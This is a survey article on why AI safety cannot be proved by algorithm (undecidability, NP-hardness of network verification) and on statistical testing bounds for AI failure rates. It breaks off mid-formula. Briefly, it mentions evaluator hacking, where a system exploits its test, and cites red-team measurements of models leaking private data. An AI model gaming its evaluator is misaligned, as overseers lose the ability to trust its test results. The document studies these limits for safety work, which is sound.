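# Probabilistic and statistical safety guarantees for AI systems whose behaviour cannot be proved safe

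## What undecidability rules out and what a statistical guarantee claims instead

A safety guarantee for a computer program is a justified claim that the program will not do some specified harmful thing. The strictest kind is a mathematical proof that covers every input the program could receive. Engineers have such proofs for some railway software and some operating-system code, but nobody has one for the general behaviour of a large language model. A statistical (or probabilistic) guarantee is a weaker claim that the system will fail no more often than a stated rate under stated conditions.

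Part of the case for settling for a weaker, statistical claim comes from computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do. A theorem from the early 1950s rules out any general method that inspects a program and always correctly determines whether it will ever behave unsafely. The theorem is narrower than it sounds, and most of the debate about what it means for AI is over how much it rules out.

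### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is the task of telling, from the text of any program and an input to it, whether the program will finish or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. To see why, suppose someone had a perfect halting checker, H. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of another program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, looping for ever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H outputs that it runs for ever. So H is wrong about D, and the same construction produces a program that any other proposed checker gets wrong.

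In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result by proving that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A semantic property concerns what a program does, such as returning the square of its input, rather than how its code is written, such as having fewer than a hundred lines. A property is trivial if all programs have it or none do. Safety, on almost any definition, is semantic, and it is non-trivial because some programs are safe and others are not, so it is undecidable.

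The link between halting and safety is easy to see in code. Let P be any program at all, x any input to it, and `unsafe()` a function that does the forbidden thing:

```
def combined():
    P(x)        # may finish, may run for ever
    unsafe()    # reached only if P(x) finishes
```

P has to run in isolation, for example in a simulator with no outside connections, so that it cannot do the forbidden thing itself. Then `combined` is unsafe if and only if P halts on x. If a perfect safety checker existed, someone could give it the text of `combined` and learn from its verdict, without running anything, whether P halts on x. This would work for every P and every x, so the checker would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so no perfect safety checker exists, whatever `unsafe()` does.

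The argument has two limits. First, if `combined` is unsafe, anyone who runs it for long enough will see the failure, but if it is safe, no amount of running it can confirm that, because a failure could still come at the next step. Second, the theorem applies only to checkers that must accept every safe program and reject every unsafe one. A tool that rejects every program it cannot prove safe will never pass an unsafe one, but it will also reject some safe ones. Type checkers in ordinary programming languages work this way.

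### The theorem applied to AI

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the reduction to superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. They split the task of containing such a system into two functions. Harm(R, D) decides whether program R, acting on the state of the world D, will harm humans, and the second function allows R to run only if the answer is no. They then defined a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer, with unlimited memory) and then a routine that harms humans. This program harms humans exactly when the Turing machine halts, so Harm is undecidable.

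The result so far concerns programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that the system can simulate any Turing machine and that the world may supply it with any input such a machine could take. From this they concluded that containment is incomputable. The mathematics is old and nobody seriously disputes it. Critics challenged the assumption, on which the conclusion depends.

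Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, made a related argument about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the objective its designers set. They assumed that a "judge" already exists, a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns true or false. This assumption sets aside the difficulty of stating what people want. Even with such a judge, they argued, no verifier can take the code of an arbitrary model and decide whether all its outputs will satisfy the judge. Their informal proof builds an adversary that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the adversary's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the adversary produces at least one output that fails the judge, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only outputs that satisfy the judge.

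*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) applies the same device to a gate that decides which modified versions of an agent to accept, by constructing a candidate that is good exactly when the gate rejects it. The paper likens this to evaluator hacking, in which a system exploits the test instead of meeting its purpose. The comparison is suggestive, but the proof shows only that every verifier gets some program wrong. Computability theory does not address whether training would ever produce that program or anything resembling it.

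### What the theorem leaves open

Many press summaries presented the Alfonseca paper as a refutation of efforts to make complex AI safe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which distinguishes arbitrary programs from particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints one harmless sentence and stops is predictable, and engineers routinely reason about much larger programs. CSER also questioned the assumption that a superintelligence could run any program, arguing that designers could build a system that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. It added that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and that a system that ran arbitrary programs for no reason could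 hardly be called intelligent.

This argument is logically correct, but it establishes only that a proof about a particular system may exist. People who verify software usually write the code with the proof in mind, and nobody writes the billions of numerical weights in a language model that way. CSER conceded that a program can be predictable in principle and still have consequences that no one foresees.

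Another reply is that real models are finite. A Turing machine has unlimited memory, whereas a language model has a fixed number of weights, stores numbers to a fixed precision and reads a limited amount of text. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer (the network design behind current language models) with fixed precision is not Turing-complete, meaning it cannot do every computation that a Turing machine can. For example, it cannot do arithmetic on expressions of unlimited length. As the text grows, rounding makes the signals that mark word positions repeat and turns very small attention weights into zero. Other researchers have proved transformers Turing-complete, but under assumptions such as precision that grows with input length.

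Undecidability does not rule out checking a finite system. If the input has L bits, one could in principle try all 2^L inputs and judge each output. But this is impractical even for short inputs. A 125-character message, at eight bits per character, has 2^1000 possible values, or about 10^301.

There are cleverer methods than trying everything, but they also have limits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) studies the basic verification question for a neural network, which is whether any input in a permitted range leads to an output in a specified range, such as a forbidden one. It considers networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Fixing which units are "on" and which are "off" turns the network into a set of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can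 solve quickly. But n units allow up to 2^n on-off patterns, which is more than 10^90 for 300 units.

Sälzer and Lange showed that the question is NP-complete. A correct on-off pattern is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one in reasonable time in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their hardness proof encodes a logic puzzle in the network, so a fast verifier could also quickly solve a vast family of puzzles for which no fast method is known. They repaired gaps in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues and found that the problem is still hard for networks with a single layer and a single output. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the hardness result in textbook form.

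Undecidability also arises for transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether any input makes a text-classifying transformer answer "accept". The question is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists study. Limiting the input length makes it decidable but NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written down. Fixed-precision arithmetic also makes it decidable, but for a broad class of such transformers the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so provably no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

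These results all concern the worst case. A particular network may have a structure that makes it easy to verify, and tools do verify small networks. But Sälzer and Lange noted in 2021 that no known complete method scaled to networks the size of those used in real applications.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the journal version of their paper, Melo and colleagues responded to their own theorem by proposing that designers force every system to stop after a fixed number of steps. A system that always stops always produces an output, which the judge can then examine. If the judge disapproves, a filter replaces the output with a harmless default. The combined system therefore satisfies the judge by construction, whatever the model inside it does.

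Forcing a system to halt makes each run checkable, but it does not make the system good. Melo and colleagues acknowledged that halting guarantees only that alignment becomes decidable, and that achieving this may be impractical. Their filter is also no more reliable than its judge. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) further objected that even where each finite system can be checked separately, no algorithm can certify all finite systems at once, and a system that rewrites itself may become any of them. This objection is fair, but it applies only to systems that change.

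### Why tools and memory bring the problem back

The reassurance from finiteness applies only to the model itself. Developers now mostly deploy models as agents, in which software called a harness passes the model's requests to a computer, returns the results and repeats the cycle until a stopping condition is met. The agent can write and run programs and store notes outside the model. Melo and colleagues had already noted that a model that must stop after a fixed number of words can sit inside an outer loop that need never stop, so the guarantee for one output does not extend to the loop.

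Qiao and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They combined fixed-precision transformers with a memory and a few tools that do nothing more complicated than look up, copy or replace text. For any Turing machine, such an agent can reproduce the machine's computation, one step per cycle. The agent's power comes from repeating this cycle with a memory that can grow, not from the transformers or tools by themselves.

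*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this to safety, using an agent too simple to be called intelligent. The agent receives an input x and asks the computer to run a harmless program p on x. If p finishes, the agent asks the computer to run a dangerous program q, and then stops. The agent is therefore unsafe on x exactly when p halts on x. This is the `combined` function with an agent in place of the two lines of code. For some programs p, deciding whether p halts on a given input is as hard as the halting problem itself. With such a p, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the agent is safe, and none can even list all the inputs on which it is safe.

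This bears directly on CSER's reply, because the agent is one particular program, fully specified and only three steps long, yet the set of its unsafe inputs is undecidable. Focusing on a single system therefore doesn't always avoid undecidability if that system can run any code its input specifies. Franco and Gershenson added that for inputs below any given length, a finite table of the unsafe ones exists, since there are only finitely many inputs, but no algorithm can produce the right table for every length.

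Real computers have finite memory and real agents have limited time and money, so every such question about them is decidable in principle. Franco and Gershenson agree. They found that with bounds on context, numerical values and running time, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems and, most theorists think, harder. Designers can still follow CSER's other suggestion, to build systems that do not run arbitrary subroutines, if they accept that those systems will be less useful. Current practice is to build agents that write and run code, because much of their value to buyers comes from that ability.

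Undecidability rules out an algorithm that gives the exact yes-or-no answer in every case. It is still possible to measure risk in advance by running an agent ten thousand times, stopping each run after an hour and counting the failures. *SoK* (2025), a paper on the security of language-model agents, therefore goes too far when it argues from Turing-completeness to the halting problem and then states that undecidability "renders risk pre-quantification impossible".

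### The statistical claim and its five parts

Alfonseca and colleagues themselves ended their proof with a concession of this kind. In practice, they wrote, one would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. Their error rate belongs to a checker that judges many machines. The guarantees that engineers seek usually concern one system over many runs, and have this form:

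*With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability of the system under distribution D within horizon T is at most ε.*

A failure is a run that violates the stated safety property, and p is the unknown probability that one run, drawn from D and stopped after T steps, is a failure. A statistical procedure takes test results and returns a number ε, with the guarantee that p ≤ ε in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the cases where people use the procedure properly.

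A statistical guarantee for a coding agent that must never delete files outside its working folder has five parts, and changing any of them makes it a different claim. The first part is the system, which includes the model's weights, its standing instructions, its tools and permissions, the harness, and the settings that control how randomly it picks words. An agent that gains access to a new tool therefore counts as a new system, and the old bound does not carry over.

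The guarantee also needs a property and a grader, which is the person, program or model that decides whether a run was a failure. For deleted files, the grader can be a short script that compares the disk before and after the run. For "gave dangerous medical advice", the grader will be a human or another model, and it will make mistakes. The procedure bounds the rate at which the grader reports failures, which equals the true failure rate only if the grader is right.

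The distribution D describes where the inputs and circumstances come from, such as a random draw from last month's user requests, each with a fresh copy of the user's files. D also has to cover the system's own randomness, which one can treat as extra random bits attached to the input. The main difference from a proof, which covers every input, is that a bound of ε permits the system to fail on any set of inputs, however large or important, if D gives the set a probability of at most ε. Failures on inputs that D never produces do not affect the bound.

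The horizon T is the number of steps, say two hundred tool calls, after which the tester stops a run and judges it. Melo and colleagues use the same forced halt for a different purpose. Stopping at T ensures that every test ends with a finite record that a grader can examine, so the halting problem does not arise in any individual test. However, with a horizon of two hundred, a file deleted at step 201 does not count as a failure. Similarly, *The Self-Improvement Problem* argues that guarantees become possible again once a gate has a fixed budget that it can compute, but they hold only for the score within that budget.

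People often confuse the two numbers in the guarantee. The bound ε is the claimed upper limit on how often the system fails, while the error allowance δ limits how often an unlucky set of tests leads the procedure to a false bound. Suppose that a thousand laboratories each use a procedure with δ = 0.05 on a system of their own. On average, at most fifty of them will publish a false bound, and the published numbers do not show which ones. For any one system, the true failure probability p is fixed, and the bound is either true or false. "95 per cent confidence" therefore does not mean that this system is safe with probability 0.95. When a bound is false, δ alone does not indicate how far p lies above it.

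A procedure can meet the definition of 95 per cent confidence without testing the system. Someone could roll a twenty-sided die and report that the failure probability is zero on a 1, and that it is at most one on any other roll. The second report is always true, so the procedure is right at least 95 per cent of the time. A reader who sees only "failure probability zero, with 95 per cent confidence" cannot tell that it came from a die, so the two numbers are informative only alongside the procedure that produced them.

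A small δ also cannot make up for a large ε. Suppose the coding agent's bound of ε = 0.001 is true. If the agent does a million runs a day, drawn from the same distribution as the test runs, it may still delete the wrong files in a thousand of them on an average day. More testing could lower δ from one in twenty to one in a billion, but if ε stayed the same, the guarantee would allow just as many deletions.

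## Whether probability gets around undecidability

Whether a guarantee that allows some failures is easier to obtain than an exact answer to the halting problem depends on where the randomness comes from. The verifier may make random choices, the program being examined may be drawn at random from a large collection, or the system may be fixed while its runs vary because its inputs and its own random choices vary. The guarantee in the previous section is of the third kind, and it avoids undecidability only because each run has a time limit.

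### Verifiers that toss coins

Many useful algorithms make random choices. Some tests for prime numbers, for example, can be wrong on any one attempt, but repeating them makes the probability of error as small as desired. No such algorithm can decide whether programs halt, even if it only has to be right with probability at least two thirds on each program. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved this in 1956, in an early study of probabilistic Turing machines, which are Turing machines with a supply of random bits.

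Suppose that such a checker, C, existed. An ordinary program could then run C on every possible sequence of coin tosses, going a little further each round, and keep two running totals. One is the combined probability of the sequences on which C has answered "halts", and the other is the same for "runs for ever". A particular sequence of ten tosses, for example, adds 1/1,024. The total for the right answer climbs to at least two thirds, so it eventually passes one half, while the total for the wrong answer never exceeds one third. The program outputs the answer whose total passes one half. It uses no randomness and makes no mistakes, so it solves the halting problem. Since that is impossible, C cannot exist.

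The argument still works if C is right only slightly more than half the time on each program. So every coin-tossing checker is right at most half the time on some program, and a majority vote over many attempts does not help with that program. A checker that sometimes gives no answer but never gives a wrong one does no better. *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) points out that an ordinary search through all the possible random bits can replace such a checker.

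De Leeuw and colleagues found one exception, a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. Tossing it often enough would reveal the digits of its bias, and those digits could encode answers to the halting problem. Nobody knows how to make such a coin. Ordinary randomness can make a verifier faster, but it does not let the verifier decide any problem that a deterministic one cannot.

### Programs picked at random

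Programs that defeat a checker, such as the program D in the previous section, are contrived, and they may be so rare that a checker could be right about nearly all programs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013; first appeared in 2006) proves this for one common kind of Turing machine.

Hamkins and Miasnikov studied a machine with n internal states and a tape of cells that starts at a left edge and continues to the right without end. Each cell holds a 0 or a 1, and a head reads and writes one cell at a time. A program is a table with 2n entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry gives the next state (which may be "halt"), the symbol to write and the direction to move. There are (4(n+1))^(2n) such tables, or 20,736 for two states. Hamkins and Miasnikov found a fast algorithm that correctly decides halting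 for a share of the tables that approaches 100 per cent as n grows, and that recognises which tables it can handle.

The proof starts from the fact that a machine with a randomly chosen table of very many states is unlikely to return to an earlier state during its first k steps. Whenever the machine enters a new state, half of the possible tables move the head left and half move it right, so the head moves like a random walk. George Pólya showed in 1921 that such a walk, starting at the left edge, will eventually step off the edge with probability 1, at which point the computation breaks off. The algorithm therefore runs the program for at most n steps and checks whether the head falls off or the program halts before any state repeats, and for nearly all large tables the head falls off.

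The easy cases in this theorem are programs that crash almost at once. Hamkins and Miasnikov called it unsatisfactory that their result depends on the type of machine. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, which is an equally standard design. For that design they could show only that about 13.5 per cent of programs are easy, because those programs have no "halt" entry in their tables. Bienvenu and colleagues still described the question for two-way tapes as open.

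Hamkins and Miasnikov also warned about what counts as a program. If text with syntax errors counts as a C++ program that does nothing, then almost every C++ program does nothing. Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, worked this out for BF, a tiny programming language with six commands and a pair of brackets that mark a loop. As strings of these eight symbols get longer, the share with matching brackets shrinks towards zero. A checker that always answers "does not halt" is right about nearly all strings because nearly all of them are not valid programs.

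This advantage disappears if only valid programs count. BF skips a loop when the current memory cell holds zero, and every cell holds zero at the start, so putting a loop containing any valid code in front of a program doesn't change what the program does. For any program with m symbols, at least one in 8^(m+2) of the valid programs of each length from m+2 upwards therefore does the same thing. That share is tiny, but it does not shrink as programs get longer, so awkward behaviour never becomes negligible. Köhler and colleagues showed that, counted this way, there is a single positive error rate that every checker meets or exceeds at infinitely many program sizes.

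Bienvenu and colleagues proved similar results for optimal machines. An optimal machine is in effect a programming language in which the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than in any other language. Giving no answer counts as an error. For such a machine, the error rate of every halting checker stays above some positive level as program length grows. This level can differ between checkers, but every checker's error rate also exceeds one common level at infinitely many lengths. Both results hold for checkers that toss coins, so using a random checker on random programs does not help either.

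The proof concerns H_n, the number of programs of at most n bits that halt. Anyone who knew H_n could find out which of these programs halt by running them all in parallel until H_n of them had stopped, since the rest never will. They could then find a string that no program of at most n bits produces. H_n therefore has no description much shorter than n bits, because such a description would give a program of at most n bits that produces this string.

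Suppose that a checker errs on at most one program in 2^d. Counting its "halts" answers gives H_n to within roughly 2^(n−d), and correcting the count takes about n − d bits, plus a few more to state d. If d is large, this describes H_n in well under n bits, which is impossible. So d cannot grow without limit, and the error rate cannot fall to zero. The same proof works for a checker that tosses coins if we add up its probabilities of answering "halts" instead of counting answers.

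This does not contradict Hamkins and Miasnikov, because in their tables every behaviour other than crashing has a vanishing share, which an optimal machine does not allow. However, the theorem gives no useful figure for the error rate, since a floor of one in 2^100 would satisfy it but be too small to matter in practice. For any target error rate, however small, some checker also meets it at infinitely many lengths, although the proof does not provide a way to find that checker.

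For cautious checkers, which may abstain but never give a wrong answer, the result depends on the programming language. Bienvenu and colleagues considered a stricter class of optimal machines, for which an algorithm can translate every program from another language while adding at most a fixed amount to its length. On these machines, every cautious checker leaves at least a fixed share of programs unanswered. The tools in the previous section that reject whatever they cannot prove safe are cautious checkers.

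### Waiting for a fixed time

A cruder method is to run the program for a while and, if it has not stopped, declare that it never will. In the `combined` function from the previous section, halting leads to the unsafe act, so this declaration amounts to passing the program as safe. Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* (2008) derives, for any k, a waiting time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2^−k of ever halting.

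To get this result, they had to assume a computable probability distribution over running times, an assumption they called crucial. Under their main example distribution, T only needs to exceed k plus a constant that depends on the machine. For an error below one in a million, k is 20, so the wait is about twenty steps plus the constant, whether the program has ten lines or ten million. The wait is short because the assumed distribution makes long running times exponentially rare, but ordinary programs differ enormously in how long they take to finish.

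Calude and Stay offered two arguments for their assumption. The first is that any computable distribution must make very long times rare. The second is that a program of N bits still running after roughly 2^(2N) steps can stop only at times with unusually short descriptions, and such times become ever sparser. The second claim is true, but the sparseness of possible stopping times does not make halting unlikely. For example, a short program can count to 2^1000 and then stop, and it will do so at one of these sparse times.

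They also acknowledged practical limits. A program can search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. On one natural machine this program is 3,484 bits long, so the threshold of 2^(2N) is more than 10^2,000 steps. The threshold also depends on the machine, because someone could design one on which this program is a single bit long, making the threshold artificially small.

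Calude and Dumitrescu (2018), in *A probabilistic anytime algorithm for the halting problem*, turned the idea into a decision rule. The rule uses an assumed distribution of running times among programs that halt to find the time by which all but a fraction ε of them have stopped. It classifies any program still running after that as non-halting. In a follow-up two years later, they conceded that the choice of distribution "can be rather subjective and hard to substantiate".

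The follow-up, *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem* (Calude and Dumitrescu), replaces the assumption with data. The tester draws a large sample of programs that halt, runs each until it stops, sorts the running times and takes one of the longest as the cut-off. At the precision used in the paper's example, the method needs about 2.3 million sampled programs to give 99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of halting programs run past the cut-off. For 0.1 per cent, the example uses a finer precision and the sample rises to 9.2 million.

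This is a statistical guarantee that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But it bounds the chance that a halting program outlasts the cut-off. Someone who sees a program reach the cut-off needs to know the chance that it will still halt. Suppose that, of a million programs, 999,000 halt and 1,000 never do, and that 0.5 per cent of the halting programs (4,995) outlast the cut-off. The rule declares those 4,995 endless along with the 1,000 that never halt, so it is wrong about 83 per cent of the programs it declares endless, even though the guarantee holds.

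The sample must also be representative. In one of the three versions of the method, the tester collects only programs that halt within a practical time limit. This excludes slow programs, so the sample's running times do not represent those of halting programs in general.

### Whether a trained model is a typical program

Most of these theorems treat every program of a given size as equally likely, but AI developers don't pick programs at random. They choose a design and then adjust billions of weights until the system scores well on its training objective, which selects for behaviour that hardly any random program has. The checker of Hamkins and Miasnikov succeeds because a typical table crashes within a few steps, and a program that can hold a conversation is one of the rare exceptions. A checker could therefore be right about 99.99 per cent of random tables and still be wrong about every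 program that people want to run.

The discouraging theorems do not carry over to trained models either. An error floor for optimal machines means that each checker errs on some share of all bit strings of a given length, but those errors could all fall on programs that no training process would produce.

A trained model really is a random draw from one collection, the models that the same training procedure could produce with different random starting weights and a different order of training data. Someone who trained a thousand models this way and examined each of them could bound the share of the collection that has a given defect. But a developer who trains a large model once has a sample of one. If the defect is "will fail at some point, however late", checking even one model for it means answering the original undecidable question. For a claim about one released model, it makes more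 sense to look at the runs of that model.

### Repeated runs of one system

For a fixed system, write the failure probability p as p_T to show its horizon T. Since every test run stops by step T, a tester can estimate p_T from the share of failures in many independent runs. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of runs, not on the system's complexity. This holds even for Franco and Gershenson's three-step agent, whose set of unsafe inputs is undecidable.

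If a limited number of random bits is enough to generate the input and drive the run, one could in principle calculate p_T exactly by trying every combination of those bits. Like trying every possible input, this is impractical, so people estimate p_T by sampling instead.

The probability that a run ever fails, with no time limit, is a different quantity, p_∞. A run that has failed by step 200 has also failed by step 300, so p_T never falls as T grows, and it approaches p_∞. Every p_T is therefore a lower bound on p_∞, and a long enough horizon makes the bound arbitrarily close. But no general method can determine how close it is.

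The proof uses the `combined` function again, with an arbitrary Turing machine M inside it. All runs of the resulting system S are identical, so p_∞ is 1 if M halts and 0 if it does not.

Suppose that some method took the code of any system and returned an upper bound on p_∞ that exceeded the true value by at most 0.4. For S, the bound would be at least 1 if M halts and at most 0.4 if it does not, so we could use the bound to decide whether any given M halts. The method would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The same argument works for any permitted excess below 1.

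Asking for only 95 per cent confidence does not make the method work. If a procedure returned such a bound with probability 0.95 for every system, it would give a randomised halting checker that is right 95 per cent of the time. By the argument of de Leeuw and colleagues, one could then convert that checker into a deterministic one, which cannot exist.

An upper bound of 1 on a probability is always available but useless. Calude and Stay similarly noted that on a universal machine, which can run every program, the best computable upper bound on the probability that a random N-bit program halts is in general 1.

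All this applies to methods that must work for every system. For a particular system, someone may know enough to bound the probability that a run first fails after step T. Adding that bound to p_T gives an upper bound on p_∞. If the system always shuts down at step T, the added bound is zero. The bound may also come from a mathematical model of how the system moves between states, although some planning problems in such models are undecidable too. It cannot come from the test runs alone, because they all stopped at T. For example, if M counts to a billion and then halts, two-hundred-step tests of S will find no failures, however many are run, even though every run of S eventually fails.

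Less contrived systems show the same gap. Suppose that at each step an agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of deleting the wrong file. Its failure probability is about 0.02 per cent over 200 steps and about 99.995 per cent over ten million. With no limit on the number of steps, the probability is 1, as it is for any system whose chance of failure per step never drops below some positive number. For most real systems, then, the useful question is how likely the system is to fail in the time it will run, not whether it will ever fail, even where someone can answer the latter. Testers can cover the whole run of an agent that starts afresh with each task and stops after 200 steps. An agent that runs for months and keeps its memory needs tests that last for months, or an assumption about what happens after the tests end.

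### AI systems as verifiers

The verifier could be an AI system. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under its definitions, a safe and trusted system cannot be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). A system is "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is "trusted" if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

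Their main example is deciding whether a program halts on every input. In the simplest case, the AI system A always answers and uses no randomness. The program that defeats A works like D in the previous section. It runs A on its own text, loops for ever if A answers "always halts", and otherwise halts.

A safe system never gives that answer, because it would be false, so the program halts. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can therefore prove that the program halts, but A itself cannot answer correctly. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any sufficiently rich and consistent system of axioms leaves some true statements unproved.

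Making A random does not help. In the full proof, the program's input includes a complete record of a run of A, including every coin toss. The program checks the record. If the record is genuine and ends in "always halts", the program produces an output that differs from its own output on that same input. That is impossible, so no such record exists for this program, and the probability that A gives the right answer, "always halts", is exactly zero.

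Panigrahy and Sharan also considered a time limit, which makes the question decidable but not always quick to answer. For any T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but a safe A has to answer "don't know" about it unless A runs for nearly T steps itself.

The mathematics is sound, but the definitions make the result narrower than its title. A system that deletes a user's files counts as safe if it never states a falsehood. Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a version for a 2026 conference on responsible computing, replaces "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", which fit the theorem better. It also extends the result to the question of whether a program ever enters a harmful state, if A always halts and does not enter such a state itself.

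The proof depends mainly on trust, meaning the assumption that A is accurate. The human's solution has the form "if A is accurate, the program halts", and the human is allowed to assume that A is accurate. A may answer only "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know", so it cannot give the same conditional answer. A second AI system that was allowed to assume A's accuracy could solve the problem as easily as a human. A person whose own verdict was built into such a program would be no more able to solve it than A is. The theorem therefore shows that a system cannot correctly answer a question designed to falsify its answer, which has little to do with how intelligent the system is. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not making a general argument that humans are superior, and they acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting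 problems.

The assumption of accuracy also has to be absolute. Someone who believes that A is right 99.9 per cent of the time cannot prove that the program halts, since this might be one of A's errors. A result on calibration addresses part of this gap. It applies to any A that always finishes and that, whenever it gives a probability of halting, is within 0.25 of the program's actual chance of halting. Any such A will abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

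In statistics, however, calibration is normally a property of averages. Of all the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, about 70 per cent should be wet. Panigrahy and Sharan require A to be nearly right about every program, so one contrived program can again break it. A guarantee that averages over a stated distribution does not have this requirement. Their theorems limit what A can answer about other programs, but they do not prevent anyone from measuring how often A itself fails within T steps.

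## What random testing of a fixed system can certify

To measure how often a fixed system fails within T steps, a tester draws inputs at random, runs the system on each and counts the failures. Pollsters and factory inspectors use much the same method. The formula that turns the count into a guarantee is short, but meeting its conditions is harder than applying it.

### The zero-failure bound

In the example of the coding agent that must never delete files outside its working folder, the system, grader, distribution D and horizon T are already fixed. The tester chooses the number of runs, n, before seeing any results, then draws n requests independently from D, runs the agent on each and grades the runs.

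Suppose that all n runs are clean. If p were greater than ε, each run would be clean with probability less than 1 − ε. Since the runs are independent, all n would be clean with probability less than (1 − ε)^n. The tester therefore picks n so that

(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ

and claims that p ≤ ε only if every run is clean. The claim can be false only if p exceeds ε, and in that case the chance of n clean runs, and so of making the claim at all, is below δ.

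Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε). For ε = 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, n must be at least 2,995. When ε is small, ln(1 − ε) is very close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n clean runs give an upper bound on ε of roughly 3/n.

Medical researchers know this as the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators expect drug companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 1,500 patients had a seizure, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the drug causes seizures in fewer than one patient in 500, but not that it never causes them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long. For an AI system, the equivalent questions are how thoroughly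 the grader checked for failures, how many runs were tested and how long each run lasted.

### When some runs fail

If k of the n runs fail, the tester can use a method that the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. The upper bound is the value of ε at which k or fewer failures in n runs would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n−i) = δ

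Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. With k = 0, only the term (1 − ε)^n remains, so the zero-failure bound is a special case. One failure in 2,995 runs raises the bound from 0.001 to about 0.0016, and five failures raise it to about 0.0035. Certifying a bound of 0.001 with one failure allowed takes about 4,740 runs.

The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. Suppose a tester intends to pass the agent after 2,995 clean runs but, on seeing a single failure, extends the test to 4,742 runs in total and passes the agent if no more failures occur. Either plan alone would pass an agent with p just above 0.001 at most 5 per cent of the time, but the combination would pass it about 7.6 per cent of the time.

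*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for running this procedure on language models. A Lumos program describes a distribution of prompts, often as random paths through a graph. In one example, each point in the graph is a question that invites a harmful answer, lines join questions with similar meanings, and a random path gives the questions for one conversation, in order. The tester draws conversations independently, grades the replies and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval.

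Chaudhary and colleagues found with 95 per cent confidence that Qwen-3 (4B), a small language model, has at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information on prompts designed to extract it. Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, gave unsafe driving advice at least 90 per cent of the time in scenes of right turns in the rain. Both figures are lower bounds on the failure probability, which take few runs to establish when failures are common. For example, 29 failures in 29 runs are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at least 0.9.

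Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied the same interval to a single prompt by sampling a model's answers to it many times. The resulting bound applies only to the prompt and randomness setting sampled. They saw no harmful answers at one setting and four at a higher setting. They used the two-sided interval, which splits δ equally between a lower and an upper bound. With no failures, its upper end at 95 per cent confidence is about 3.7/n, compared with 3/n for the one-sided bound.

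Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but weaker bound. The chance that the observed share of failures falls short of p by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

p ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

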